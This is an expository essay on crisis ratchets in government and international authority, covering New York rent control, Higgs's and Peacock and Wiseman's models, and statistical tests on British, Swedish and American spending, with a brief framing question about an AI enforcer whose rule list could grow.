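# Crisis ratchets: how emergencies expand state and international authority, and whether an AI enforcer would follow the pattern

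## What counts as a crisis ratchet

A crisis ratchet is an expansion of authority that begins in a crisis and that the people in charge only partly reverse afterwards, leaving authority above the level it would otherwise have reached. The name comes from a toothed wheel with a catch that lets it turn forward but not back. Economists and historians first used the idea to explain why national governments grew so much in the twentieth century. Political scientists have since applied it to international bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO) and the United Nations Security Council. It also bears on proposals for an AI enforcer, meaning an AI system, or an agency relying on one, with authority to enforce a short list of rules, such as a ban on certain weapons or on dangerous AI development. If crises ratchet authority upward, they could lengthen that list.

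### Rent control in New York

The economist Robert Higgs, in *Government Growth*, gives New York City's rent controls as an example of a wartime power that stayed. In 1942 Congress passed the Emergency Price Control Act, which let the federal Office of Price Administration cap rents. The agency at first declined to do so in New York, saying the city had too many vacant apartments to need it. After a riot in Harlem in August 1943 and threats of rent strikes, the agency froze every rent in the city on November 1 at its level of the previous March 1 (Rent Guidelines Board 2020). The board, a city body, now sets increases for most regulated apartments.

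Congress kept extending rent control after the war, the state took it over in 1951, and in 1962 the state passed it to the city. In the New York State Legislature's *Local Emergency Housing Rent Control Act* (1962), lawmakers found that a housing emergency "created by war, the effects of war and the aftermath of hostilities" still existed, and they told the city to decide every three years whether it continued. The city's legislators last voted that it did in March 2024, with 1.41% of rental apartments vacant against a legal threshold of 5%, according to the New York City Council's *Council also passed legislation to require Department of Education to report on actual class sizes* (2024). The Furman Center's *Rent Control* counts 51 municipalities in New York State that still have rent control, a program for places that have not declared the postwar emergency over.

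A crisis ratchet has three parts: a shock, a grant of power, and persistence after the shock has passed. Any of them can be missing. During the Great Depression, New Yorkers suffered a shock, but it led to no grant of power over rents. Rents had already fallen and many apartments stood empty, so capping rents offered tenants little. After the First World War, a shock did lead to a grant of power, but almost none of that power lasted. Building had collapsed, vacancies fell below 1%, and in 1920 the state gave its courts power to review rents. Builders then added hundreds of thousands of apartments, the vacancy rate climbed towards 8%, and in June 1929 the rent laws expired, leaving only some protection against unjust eviction.

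### Principals, agents and mandates

In political science, a principal is whoever grants authority and can in theory withdraw it, such as voters, a legislature, or the member states of an international organization. An agent is the body that receives the authority and acts on it, and its mandate is the set of tasks and powers it has formally received. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling*, define delegation as a conditional grant of authority by member states to an independent body. "Conditional" means that the members can take the authority back, though they may lose a good deal by doing so. States delegate for practical reasons, such as making their promises credible or getting information that governments would otherwise keep to themselves.

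The Rent Guidelines Board is an agent with a narrow mandate. It decides how much rents may rise, but a state agency and the courts punish landlords who charge more. It also cannot release apartments from regulation, because the City Council decides that. *The Concept of International Delegation* points out that a precisely worded rule may also indicate a low level of delegation, since precision leaves the agent less to decide.

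Most real arrangements have several layers. New York's voters elect a state legislature, the legislature empowered the city, and the city set up a rent agency, so the city was both the legislature's agent and the rent agency's principal. In 1971 the legislature, as the city's principal, barred it from adopting rent rules stricter than those already in force.

International bodies complicate this because they have many principals, who often disagree. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, warns that simply dividing states from organizations can mislead. The strongest members often steer the organization, and the weaker ones receive its orders. The Security Council is the clearest example. It is a committee of governments, so when it binds every other government, the "agent" is a subset of the principals.

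### Who drives the growth

Principals sometimes hand an agent new tasks. In the euro crisis that began in 2010, governments lending to countries such as Greece wanted spending cuts and reforms in return. They had the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund (the Troika) negotiate and monitor those conditions. Kreuder-Sonnen describes this as an informal delegation led by Germany. The three institutions had some discretion over the details, but the lending governments pushed for the arrangement.

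In another account, the agent takes on tasks on its own initiative. The usual version is mission creep, in which a body's tasks grow beyond its mandate in small steps that attract little notice. Kreuder-Sonnen traces one explanation to *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations*, where Hawkins, Lake and colleagues write of agency slack, or "independent action by an agent that is undesired by the principal". Mandates have gaps, staff know more about their own work than the members do, and divided members find it hard to impose a penalty, so small oversteps often go unpunished. In a sociological explanation, experts in a bureaucracy come to describe problems in ways that call for more work by their own organization. They may sincerely believe these descriptions, so the explanation doesn't require self-interest.

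In other cases, the agent acts first and the principals ratify afterwards. When the respiratory disease SARS spread in 2003, the rules in force since 1969 allowed the WHO's staff to publish information about outbreaks only with the approval of the state concerned. But the staff publicly criticized China and advised travelers to postpone non-essential trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong, later extending the warnings to a total of ten areas. No member state had authorized this in advance. Members can ratify such actions by adopting a new rule or by accepting the practice until it becomes normal. Kreuder-Sonnen calls such sudden and open expansions "authority leaps" and finds a trend towards normality in both this case and the Troika's.

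Which of these stories applies affects how useful a tightly worded mandate is. The mandate can restrain an agent that seeks more power, but it does little to stop principals who want to give the agent more, since they can rewrite it whenever they like.

The explanations need to be distinguished carefully, because the body that issues an order may not be the one that wanted it. Most eurozone governments, including Germany's, supported the European Central Bank behind the scenes when it began to act as lender of last resort to governments in 2010 and 2012. The bank had appeared to be expanding its own power, since the European treaties had rather explicitly denied it that role. In New York in 1943, by contrast, the Office of Price Administration already had the power to freeze rents but had to be pushed into using it, which is hard to explain if agencies tend to grab power.

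### Growth that is not a ratchet

An agency's budget and its authority can grow separately. A legislature that doubles an inspectorate's funds so that it can visit twice as many factories under the same law gives it no new authority. Letting the inspectors shut a factory down does, even if their budget stays the same. Higgs distinguishes a government's size, which economists usually measure by its spending as a share of national output, from its scope, the number of matters it tries to influence, and from its power to coerce. These can change decades apart. Congress widened federal scope and power with the Social Security Act of 1935, but the program had no major effect on federal spending until about twenty years later. Rent control hardly shows in public accounts because landlords bear most of the direct cost, so a study that counts only spending will miss it.

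Governments also grow without crises. In figures that Higgs reprints, British public spending rose from 12.7% of GDP in 1913 to 26.2% in 1920 and was 30.0% in 1937, which fits the pattern of a ratchet. In Sweden, which was neutral in the First World War, spending rose only from 10.4% to 10.9% between 1913 and 1920. But between 1960 and 1980 it rose from 31.0% to 60.1%, compared with 43.0% in Britain in 1980. There was no war to explain that increase, which apparently came from ordinary politics.

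Mission creep differs from a crisis ratchet mainly in its timing. It needs no shock and is hard to date to a particular month, whereas a ratchet has a clear date and is usually announced publicly. The European Central Bank, for example, had to expand its role openly, because its interventions calmed investors only if investors noticed them.

A ratchet is hardest to distinguish from a lasting change in the underlying need. If a crisis reveals or creates a lasting problem, keeping the power used to address it may be sensible. Much of New York's present rent regulation has a cause of its own. The New York City Independent Budget Office's *Segments of the Rent Stabilized Housing Stock* (2026) traces many of its basic parameters to a 1974 law, which the state passed in response to low vacancy rates and concern about large rent increases. The 2023 vacancy rate was the lowest since 1968, so the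 council's vote to extend the law looks like a judgment about current conditions. Michael Tobman, a spokesman for landlords, saw the vote differently. CBS News' *New York City Council passes continuation of rent stabilization law* quotes him as saying that everyone knows the council will extend the law "because we have a permanent housing emergency".

An emergency power may also prolong the need that justifies it. Landlords commonly argue that rent limits discourage investment in housing, and if they are right, controls help to prolong the shortage. The Rent Guidelines Board answers that the city's two great building booms of the twentieth century took place under strict controls on existing apartments. It attributes the tight market since then to such things as the loss of cheap building sites and more restrictive zoning. But lawmakers had exempted new buildings from control during both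 booms. The booms therefore show that the city could combine construction with controls on older apartments, but they don't settle whether those controls did any harm.

### Four questions for every case

1. What power was new?
2. Who initiated the expansion?
3. What would have happened without the crisis?
4. What did the principals later withdraw?

New York had already regulated rents before the wartime freeze of 1943. Under the laws of 1920, judges reviewed rent increases for "reasonableness" one at a time, when a tenant brought a challenge. The freeze capped the rent on every apartment in advance and gave an administrator the job of adjusting the caps. The push for it came from left and liberal housing groups, which lobbied both the mayor and the federal agency, and the agency gave in after the riot.

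Rollback, the later withdrawal or limiting of a power gained in a crisis, has been extensive but incomplete. The state released some 600 expensive apartments from rent control in 1958, and the city released about 12,000 more in two rounds during the 1960s. A much larger change came in 1971, when the state ended control of any apartment whose tenant moved out. There were 1.8 million controlled apartments when the city took over the program in 1962, and about 24,020 in a 2023 survey, according to the Rent Guidelines Board's *Rent Control*. But most apartments that leave rent control pass into rent stabilization, a second system that the city created in 1969 and that covered about 960,600 apartments in the same survey. The original wartime program has almost disappeared, while the government's authority to limit private rents remains. Counting that authority, rather than only the original program,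 fits the definition of a ratchet better, because a government can abolish a program and keep the authority under another name.

Britain rolled back its wartime rent controls more cleanly, though slowly. *Private rented housing* (Wilson, 2022), a briefing for the British Parliament, records that Britain limited rents in response to shortages during and after both world wars. Parliament lifted the limits for most new private lettings from January 1989, more than four decades after the second war ended. Sitting tenants kept their old terms, and the number of those tenancies has dwindled since. An observer writing in 1980 could have mistaken British rent control for a permanent legacy of war.

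The hardest question is what would have happened anyway, because nobody can observe the counterfactual trend, which is the path authority or spending would have followed without the crisis. The size of a ratchet is the gap between the actual level some time after the crisis and the counterfactual level at the same date. Suppose an agency enforces 10 rules when a crisis begins. Its principals raise the number to 30, but five years later they have cut it to 18. Measured from the starting point, the gain is 8 rules. If the principals had been adding one rule a year before the crisis and would have continued, they would have reached 15 anyway, so the crisis accounts for only 3. If they would have sped up and reached 18 without the crisis, there is no ratchet. The graph would show the same steep climb, partial fall and plateau above the old level in every case.

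Higgs argues that trends and crises interact, which is a reason to distrust the obvious remedy of extending the pre-crisis trend. Each crisis changes the institutions and opinions that shape the following decades, so an American trend drawn up to 1940 already contains the effects of the First World War and the Depression. It would be better to compare similar places, one with the crisis and one without. But world wars leave few places untouched, and a body like the WHO has no counterpart that went through the same period without the epidemic.

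New York's own history suggests that it might well have ended up with some form of rent regulation without the Second World War. A state legislative committee concluded in 1946 that the housing shortage had begun to return as early as 1936, hidden because poor families were sharing apartments. The state had regulated rents once before when vacancies were scarce, and in 1969 the city acted again as vacancy rates fell sharply, mostly on buildings too new for wartime control to have covered. But the war did affect the form of regulation. When the city took charge in 1962, its legal maximum rents were the frozen rents of 1943 with later adjustments. The war probably explains when rent control began and how it was designed better than it explains why the city regulates rents today.

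Plans that predate a crisis can narrow the plausible answers about what would have happened without it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the UN Security Council ordered all states to criminalize support for terrorists and freeze their funds. The order built on a 1999 convention that only a minority of UN members had ratified by then. Much of its content therefore existed before the crisis, and more governments might have accepted it in time. The Council made these measures binding on every state, whether or not it had agreed to them.

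## From wartime budgets to Higgs's model, 1961–1987

Economists began studying the crisis ratchet through government budgets, because governments record their spending better than their authority. In 1953 the US National Bureau of Economic Research invited the British economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman to fill a gap in the statistics of British public expenditure. In *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961), they report that spending grew in jumps, with a series of plateaus, each higher than the last, separated by peaks during war or preparation for war.

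### The British plateaus

Between 1890 and 1955, British government spending grew tenfold in real terms, while national output somewhat more than doubled. The table shows spending as a percentage of gross national product, calculated from accounts Peacock and Wiseman compiled. Civil spending means everything except defense, interest on the national debt, war pensions and smaller war-related payments.

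| Year | All government spending | Civil spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 8.9% | 4.9% |
| 1913 | 12.4% | 7.9% |
| 1918 | 51.7% | – |
| 1924 | 23.7% | 12.0% |
| 1935 | 24.4% | 15.9% |
| 1943 | 73.9% | – |
| 1950 | 39.0% | 25.8% |
| 1955 | 36.6% | 22.1% |

Government spending settled at a higher level after each war, even when Peacock and Wiseman excluded war-related costs. They subtracted debt interest, then war pensions and compensation for war damage, then peacetime defense. They warn that subtracting defense probably removes too much, since a government with a smaller army might well have spent the savings on something else.

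The period between the wars is the most informative part of the table. Total spending barely moved between 1924 and 1935, but its composition changed. Debt interest and other payments left over from the war fell from 8.7% of output to 5.4%, while civil spending rose by almost four percentage points. As war costs fell, the government seems to have shifted the money to civil spending instead of reducing the total.

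### A limit that war moves

Peacock and Wiseman explain the plateaus by assuming that governments like to spend money, citizens dislike paying taxes, and governments have to take some account of what citizens want. The same person can want better schools and object to the taxes that would pay for them. In quiet times, the objection to taxes usually limits spending, so it grows only about as fast as the economy.

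Peacock and Wiseman argue that people's ideas of a "tolerable" tax burden are fairly stable in normal times, but that a large upheaval can destroy them. In a war people accept taxes they would have refused before, and they go on accepting them afterwards because, as Peacock and Wiseman put it, it is "harder to get the saddle on the horse than to keep it there". This lasting rise in the taxes people will accept is called the displacement effect.

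British opinion moved in this way. Before the First World War, some authorities thought the statistician Robert Giffen extreme for suggesting that the state could reasonably take 10% of national income. After the war, the state took two to three times that share without much public disapproval, and after the Second World War it took nearly 40%. The wars also improved the government's ability to collect taxes. Peacock and Wiseman point out that tax officials learned to assess people on lower incomes during the first war. During the second, the government began deducting income tax from wages at source and introduced a "temporary" purchase tax.

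Some of the extra revenue went to things that governments had wanted before the war but had not dared to tax for. War also created new demands through what Peacock and Wiseman call an "inspection effect", in which people notice problems they had previously ignored. Bombing, for example, made it necessary to replace Britain's voluntary hospital services, and by the end of the war the public wanted state health care to continue.

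The Napoleonic Wars were a major upheaval but fit this account badly, because Peacock and Wiseman found no lasting rise in the government's share of output after them. They suggest that some of the money freed as debt payments later fell may have gone to civil spending, but their main explanation is political. Nineteenth-century politicians such as William Gladstone treated low spending as an aim in itself. Supporters of this doctrine worried that war taxes would outlast the war, because a government could always find a use for the money. The doctrine lost ground from the 1880s as more people who stood to gain from social spending got the vote, and the Treasury later lost much of its power to block other departments' plans. A war can therefore raise the limit on taxes without producing a ratchet, if nobody in power wants to spend more.

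Wars also moved authority upwards within the state. Central government ran the war effort and collected the new taxes, and local councils found it hard to defend their independence during the fighting. After 1945, for instance, local authorities lost responsibility for hospitals to an independent body. Peacock and Wiseman call this upward shift the concentration process and stress that it also happens in peacetime, as transport improves and people come to expect the same services everywhere.

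Peacock and Wiseman were careful about how much they attributed to war. They note that spending was growing so fast just before the First World War that the same rate, continued until 1955, would have given the government roughly the share it had by then. If spending would have kept growing at that rate without the wars, then the wars changed when the British state grew but had little effect on its size by 1955. Peacock and Wiseman answer that nobody knows what would have happened without the wars, and that an upheaval could also displace spending downwards. Later statistical work partly supports them. Henry and Olekalns (2010), in *Peacock and Wiseman's displacement hypothesis*, found four structural breaks in British data going back to 1836, two of which coincided with major upheavals.

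### Recessions as the trigger

The economist Richard Bird suggested that the effect could occur without a war. In a recession, output falls while the government maintains or increases its spending, so the ratio of spending to output rises. If spending then grows along with the recovery, the ratio never falls all the way back. The first half of this account fits Britain during the Great Depression. From 1929 to 1931, output fell by 12% in money terms and spending rose by 6%, which raised the ratio from 23.9% to 28.8%. About two thirds of that increase would have occurred even if spending had not risen. The second half does not fit, because the ratio was back down to 24.4% by 1935. Peacock and Wiseman concluded that the slump caused no displacement in Britain, while in the United States federal spending shifted upwards markedly. A rise in the ratio caused by falling output also doesn't show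 that the state gained authority, since the government may be doing the same things as before.

### Higgs's five stages

Robert Higgs wanted to explain how the American government had come to control so much of the economy, rather than why it spent so much. *Crisis, bigger government, and ideological change* (Higgs, 1985) divides a crisis into five stages: normality, expansion, maturity, retrenchment and a new normality. Two years later, he used this model as the framework for *Crisis and Leviathan*, a history of American government from the 1890s to the 1980s.

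The article's diagram plots the logarithm of government's size against time. On a log scale, equal distances represent equal percentage changes, so a government that grows by 2% every year appears as a straight line. Higgs's line rises gently before the crisis, climbs steeply as the crisis begins, levels off, drops steeply when the crisis ends, and then rises gently again from a higher starting point. A second line extends the first gentle slope to show how large government would have been without the crisis.

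For simplicity, Higgs draws the drop about as steep as the rise and gives both periods of normality the same growth rate. He says readers can relax those assumptions. He insists on four others:

1. The expansion is sudden and large.
2. The retrenchment is large too, so the government really does give up much of what it gained.
3. When the retrenchment ends, government is still above the counterfactual trend.
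4. Government then grows fast enough to stay above that trend indefinitely, presumably until the next crisis.

The fourth condition is easy to overlook, but a simple example shows why it matters. Suppose an index of the government's authority stands at 100 and is growing by 2% a year. A crisis doubles it to 200, and after the retrenchment, ten years from the start, it stands at 130. Without the crisis it would have reached 121.9, so the crisis raised it by 8.1 points, or 6.6%.

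If the index goes on growing at 2%, that percentage gap never closes. After another ten years the index is at 158.5 instead of 148.6, and the two lines run parallel on the log diagram. But suppose growth slows to 1.5%, perhaps because voters have become wary of new powers, while the counterfactual trend continues at 2%. The lines then meet after about 13 years, at roughly 158, and authority is back at the level it would have reached without the crisis. A historian would therefore find a ratchet ten years after the shock but not 25 years after it.

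Higgs also allows for the opposite possibility, that crises keep ordinary growth going. Several scholars he cites argued that high wartime taxes accustomed Americans to the levies that later paid for the welfare state. Without the wars, growth might have gradually stopped. The size of the ratchet therefore depends on how fast the index would have grown without a crisis, which no one can observe. If that rate were 1% a year instead of 2%, the index in the example would have reached 110.5 after ten years, and the crisis would account for 19.5 points instead of 8.1.

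The vertical axis is also a problem, because it represents an ideal index of authority that does not exist. Higgs reports that conventional measures of government's size show the ratchet pattern, and he says there are good reasons to think a true measure would too. He then takes the pattern for granted and devotes the rest of his argument to its causes.

### Why governments take command

It is easy to see why a war makes a government spend more, but Higgs finds it much less obvious why a war should make a government direct the economy. The government could in principle tax heavily and buy everything it needed at market prices, including the services of soldiers. In both world wars the American government instead drafted men, fixed prices and decided which industries would get scarce materials.

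He suggests that command measures hide costs. If an army needs a million men and would have to offer $5,000 a year to attract them, paying that wage puts $5 billion in the budget, where every taxpayer can see it. If the government drafts the men and pays them $1,000 each, the budget shows $1 billion. The draftees bear most of the $4 billion difference, which no public account records. Price controls work in much the same way. The government pays for what it takes, which makes the exchange look fair, but it pays less than the market price, and nobody knows exactly how much less.

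Higgs combines this with an idea from the political scientist Eric Nordlinger, that officials in a democracy have preferences of their own and regularly act on them. Officials have the most freedom to do so in an emergency, because citizens want the government to act at once and have little patience for debate. Felix Frankfurter, then a law professor, complained in 1932 that people were treating any plea for deliberation as obstruction. Voters therefore demand action, but officials choose what form it takes. Higgs doesn't assume that officials are selfish, since some may sincerely believe they are serving the public interest. He also doesn't think they can do as they like, because support for even a popular war falls as its costs become plain. This gives officials a reason to hide those costs.

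His account is therefore hard to classify as either principal-driven or agent-driven growth. Voters do demand action, but they ask for relief from the crisis and may have no opinion about controls on steel or aluminum. At the time, a voter who wanted the expansion could behave exactly like one whom officials had misled about its cost.

Defenders of wartime controls say that markets move too slowly, that companies won't retool for a war that may soon end, and that private investors can't raise the vast sums required. Higgs answers that the men and materials did move, so the obstacle cannot have been physical. If the government could have bought them with tax revenue, it didn't need controls; if it could not have raised enough, he concludes, it valued the war effort more than its citizens did.

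That conclusion is premature, because compulsion may deliver what most citizens want but could not have organized voluntarily. A person can want the country to win and still hope that somebody else will do the fighting, and a supplier who knows that the army has no alternative can hold out for an enormous price. Compulsion would still hide costs, so Higgs may be right about the effects of command measures but wrong about why governments adopt them. To show that governments adopted them to hide costs, a historian would need evidence that officials considered paying openly and rejected it because voters would notice.

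### Why controls leave a residue

Citizens presumably find out about the costs eventually, so Higgs needs another hypothesis to explain why they don't take back all the new powers. Many scholars pointed to bureaucratic self-interest. A wartime agency acquires staff and clients who benefit from it and fight to keep it. It also employs most of the experts on its own work, who testify that the work is valuable.

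Higgs accepts that this happens but thinks it explains too little. In the encyclopedia article on government growth, Higgs says that wartime powers became part of statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings. Much of what survives a crisis is therefore not an agency, and a court ruling has no staff to lobby for it. The theory also depends on the public not noticing, or not caring, that a small group is living at its expense. Ambitious politicians have good reason to point this out, as Senator William Proxmire did when he won attention with his Golden Fleece Awards, which ridiculed wasteful federal spending. When a program is well known and no politician bothers to attack it, Higgs infers that most voters don't much mind it.

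Higgs looks for a change in what people believe, and he borrows a model of it from the economics of technology. Manufacturers who use a lot of machinery learn mainly how to improve machinery, which gives them a reason to use still more of it. Something similar may happen with government controls. Officials who run a controlled economy get better at it, and their controls become less irritating, while almost nobody learns how to make markets work better. Citizens discover that the more alarming predictions were wrong, since elections take place on schedule and churches stay open even though the government tells factories how to use rubber. Some people build careers in the agencies or in favored industries, and the government advertises its successes throughout. By the end, many people like the controls, or at least tolerate them, and will be more willing to accept them next time.

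Higgs concedes that experience with controls can also turn opinion against government, since it gives opponents plenty of bad examples. He presumes that opinion in the United States moved more towards government than away from it, and leaves it to historical research to confirm this.

The hypothesis is hard to test because nobody observes ideology directly. Explaining the growth of government by a change in beliefs is circular if the growth is the only evidence of the change. Higgs recognizes this problem and proposes independent evidence, such as shifts in the language and values of influential people. But even good evidence that beliefs changed would not show whether people had learned from accurate information. If experience corrected exaggerated fears about controls, the later acceptance of controls was reasonable. If officials had hidden the costs, experience misled people. Both kinds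 of learning produce an incomplete retrenchment.

### Three American powers and their later use

On March 6, 1933, in peacetime, Franklin Roosevelt closed the country's banks under a law passed during the First World War. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 let the president regulate or prohibit dealings in gold and foreign exchange, and Woodrow Wilson had used it to stop unlicensed gold exports. Closing the banks was the first of several steps that took the United States off the gold standard for good. In the depression of the 1890s, though, Grover Cleveland's administration had defended the gold standard despite heavy political damage. Higgs suggests that wartime experience had made influential people more willing to accept restrictions by 1933.

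Federal protection of trade unions also began in wartime. Wilson created the War Labor Board by executive order to prevent strikes in war industries, and the board supported workers' right to organize and bargain collectively. Congress wrote almost the same rights into the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933. The Supreme Court struck that law down in 1935, but Senator Robert Wagner soon got the rights reinstated in the National Labor Relations Act. Higgs reads the first two grants as bargains in which the government wanted uninterrupted production in 1918 and, in 1933, union acceptance of a plan that gave industrialists monopoly power. After the Second World War, Congress made some wartime restraints on unions permanent in the Taft-Hartley Act, so federal authority over labor relations grew even when unions lost ground.

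The courts preserved a third power. In 1916, with railroad unions threatening a national strike, Congress passed the Adamson Act at Wilson's urging. The act nominally set an eight-hour day, but in effect it raised wages at the railroads' expense without letting them charge higher rates. The Supreme Court upheld it by five votes to four. Justice Mahlon Pitney, dissenting, said that if the public needed the trains to run, Congress could perhaps have met the workers' demands with public money. Higgs thinks governments prefer to avoid such open spending. In 1934 the Court cited the Adamson ruling when it upheld Minnesota's Depression-era moratorium on foreclosures. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that an emergency does not create power but may furnish the occasion for using it.

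The three links differ in strength. Roosevelt invoked the 1917 statute itself, and the Court cited its own earlier decision. For the unions, the main evidence is that the three declarations use nearly identical words. All three links show that law from one crisis was available in the next, but Higgs's hypothesis also requires that the earlier crisis changed people's beliefs, which in 1985 he proposed as a subject for archival work. He wanted to know, for instance, whether anyone in 1933 appealed to the experience of the First World War when arguing about gold. The Depression was severe enough that a government with no wartime precedent might have done much the same.

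### Scope, spending and Samuels's objection

Higgs uses "Big Government", capitalized, for wide authority over economic decisions, and "big government" for heavy spending on traditional tasks. Spending can fall while authority grows, because a government can replace purchases with commands. A ban on gold exports costs the Treasury almost nothing, and the railroads, not taxpayers, paid for the Adamson Act. Hiring a huge volunteer army makes government big only in the ordinary sense, while drafting the same army costs the Treasury less but gives government more authority.

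In Peacock and Wiseman's account, citizens see the taxes, pay them and get used to them. Higgs instead thinks citizens tolerate the expansion partly because they can't see what it costs. The two mechanisms can operate together, since a wartime government may raise taxes and impose controls at the same time. But publishing the cost of every emergency measure would weaken only the mechanism Higgs describes.

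Scope is much harder to measure than spending, and measurements depend on what people count as government control. Samuels (1993), in *The Growth of Government*, objects that Higgs's explanation rests on a particular ideological view of law and the economy. He thinks Higgs misunderstands some fundamentals, including the scope of economic command and control, and doesn't deal adequately with other explanations.

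Higgs, for example, counts federal protection of unions as an expansion of government. But employers who broke strikes before 1933 could also call on the state, through courts that enforced their property rights and contracts. If that enforcement counts as government involvement, the Wagner Act changed which side the government supported, and the expansion was much smaller than if the Act brought government into a private matter.

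The objection makes any overall index of authority look doubtful, and Higgs's diagram depends on one. It does little to weaken the narrower observation that no statute let the president prohibit gold exports in this way before 1917, and that one did afterwards. Tracing a specific power from its grant to its later use avoids most of the argument about what counts as government, but it can't show how much government grew in total.

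### Extensions in 2025

*The Independent Review* published a symposium on the model in 2025. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk 2025) introduces the symposium and summarizes its four papers, which mostly apply and extend Higgs's ideas and are not attempts to refute them. Hall and Yonk, the symposium's editors, are fellows of the Independent Institute, which publishes the journal, and they hope such research will show how to slow or reverse government growth.

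Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall modify Higgs's model in their study of American nuclear weapons, which the government developed out of fear of Nazi Germany and then expanded because of the Soviet Union. They call such crises "compounded". In Higgs's terms, a second crisis began before the retrenchment from the first was complete. They also use ideology to explain why no government has used nuclear weapons since 1945 and why arsenals began to shrink from the mid-1960s, so their version of the model includes some rollback.

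Ryan Yonk and Alec Stamm go further and treat crises as part of the process. In their study of relations between the United States and China since the 1970s, each country's expansion of power creates a crisis for the other, which then expands its own power, so the ratchet has fewer chances to unwind. Arms races and trade disputes seem to work somewhat like this. But Higgs could compare a government before and after a shock, and when two rivals keep provoking each other, there may be no calm period to use as a baseline.

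Elisha Denkyirah and Raymond March ask whether Operation Warp Speed, the American program to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, is an emerging ratchet. They point out that the federal government kept funding production after the emergency had ended and demand had dropped sharply. This alone is weak evidence, because Covid-19 outlasted the emergency and governments routinely pay for vaccines. The evidence would be stronger if officials had gained a new power over drug companies and later used it to fight another disease.

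Mikayla Novak returns to the interest groups that Higgs had played down. She argues that people who profit from emergency measures use moral arguments and emotional appeals to protect their gains. Interests and ideas then reinforce each other, which seems more realistic than explaining events by only one of them. This interaction also makes Higgs's second hypothesis harder to test, since a shift in public language after a crisis might reflect either what people learned or what the beneficiaries paid to promote.

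Hall and Yonk's figures on government jobs suggest that much of government's growth had causes outside Higgs's model. Federal employment grew from 1.9 million in 1950 to 3 million in 2024. From 1955 to 2024, state employment rose from 1.1 million to 5.4 million and local employment from 3.5 million to nearly 15 million. Higgs's great crises mainly expanded federal power, but most of the new public employees since the 1950s have worked for states, cities and counties. Higgs never claimed that crises explained all growth, and employment is a poor measure of authority. Still, anyone who credits crises with the size of American government as a whole has to explain why state and local governments, which crises affected least, added so many workers.

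## Testing the ratchet on spending and regulation

Economists have tested the crisis ratchet mainly on public spending. Some look for structural breaks, which are dates when the level or growth rate of spending changes permanently, and check whether they coincide with wars and depressions. Others measure persistence, or how much of an unexpected rise in spending remains years later. Still others test for asymmetry, meaning that government's share of output rises more in bad years than it falls in good ones.

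Spending can pass one of these tests and fail another. If a parliament doubled pensions in a calm year and never cut them, spending would show a break and strong persistence without any crisis.

### Breaks and lasting shocks

Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, examined American federal spending since 1800. Spending appears to ratchet up four times, at the Civil War, the two world wars and the Great Depression. Holcombe then accounted for war-related spending and for serial correlation, the tendency of each year's figure to resemble the previous year's, which can make a slow return to normal look like a permanent shift. Only the First World War and the Depression still stood out clearly, and both occurred around the time of a major increase in the trend growth rate of federal spending early in the twentieth century. Holcombe therefore doubts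 the ratchet theory and thinks the real puzzle is why spending grew so much faster in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth.

Higgs argues that crises change the beliefs that drive later growth. If so, the faster trend is a result of the crises, not evidence against their lasting effect. But it could also have had other causes, such as the income tax amendment, which the states ratified in 1913, before the war began. Spending figures from one country with one change of trend aren't enough to separate these explanations.

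Goff (1998), in *Persistence in Government Spending Fluctuations*, used American data from 1889 to 1995 and reached a conclusion more favorable to Peacock and Wiseman. Goff fitted models that predict spending from its own past, then traced how a single unexpected change affected spending in later years. A second method, from the economist John Cochrane, tests whether changes over long periods are as large as they would be if no shock ever faded. Both methods showed that supposedly temporary shocks had strong lasting effects, and that persistence increased during the century.

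A ratchet, however, holds in only one direction. If unexpected cuts last as long as unexpected increases, spending is persistent but has no tendency to climb. Durevall and Henrekson (2010) make this objection to Goff's study in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure*. Shocks could explain growth only if upward ones were larger or more frequent than downward ones, and Goff's models don't test for that. Durevall and Henrekson add that a model containing only spending may pick up the persistence of something it leaves out. Goff ran some further tests that included output but left out population growth.

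Henry and Olekalns studied British spending using methods that remain reliable when a data series changes its behavior partway through. They found four breaks since 1836, but only two coincided with major upheavals, so spending apparently also shifted twice for other reasons. A break that coincides with a war is consistent with the displacement effect, but we can't tell from the date alone whether voters had come to tolerate higher taxes or the government had new pensions to pay.

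### Bad years against good years

The asymmetry test examines whether government's share of output rises more in bad years than it falls in good ones. Suppose a government spends 40% of output. In a bad year, income is 2% below trend and the spending share rises by 3%, to 41.2%. In a good year, income is 2% above trend, but the share falls by only 1%, to about 40.8%. The two deviations from trend were the same size, yet the share ended up higher than it started. Enough repetitions would produce a large government without any war.

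Durevall and Henrekson estimate a fuller version of this idea, using records that begin in 1800 for Sweden and 1830 for Britain and run to 2006. In slightly simplified notation, their equation is:

Δs(t) = a + c₁Δs(t−1) + c₂Δs(t−2) + p₁P(t) + p₂P(t−1) + n₁N(t) + n₂N(t−1) + e(t)

- s(t) is the logarithm of government spending as a share of GDP in year t. Δs(t) is its change since the year before, which is roughly the percentage change in the share, and a is a constant.
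- c₁ and c₂ measure how much this year's change depends on the changes one and two years earlier.
- P(t) is the gap between income per person and its trend, also in logarithms, when income is above trend. In other years it is zero.
- N(t) is the same gap when income is below trend, so it is negative in bad years and zero otherwise.
- p₁ and n₁ measure the response in the same year, and p₂ and n₂ the response a year later.
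- e(t) is whatever the other terms fail to explain.

The long-run response of the share's growth to good times is (p₁ + p₂) / (1 − c₁ − c₂), and the response to bad times is (n₁ + n₂) / (1 − c₁ − c₂). A ratchet requires the good-times response to be larger. N is negative in a bad year, so a negative response to bad times means the share goes up. In the example above, the responses are −0.5 in good times and −1.5 in bad times, a difference of +1.

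The table gives the estimated difference for each country. Positive numbers point towards a ratchet.

| Period | Sweden | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Before the First World War | −0.49 | 3.24 |
| 1923–1936 | 1.78 | 2.45 |
| After the Second World War | −0.39 | 2.74 |
| 1923–2006 | −0.05 | −0.45 |

None of the Swedish differences is statistically significant. In Britain, the difference is significant at the 1% level for 1923–1936 but only at the 10% level for the postwar period. Between the wars, British spending behaved much as the theory predicts. Each 1% fall in income below trend raised the spending share by about 1.9% in the same year, and good years didn't lower it. But this result is based on 14 annual observations.

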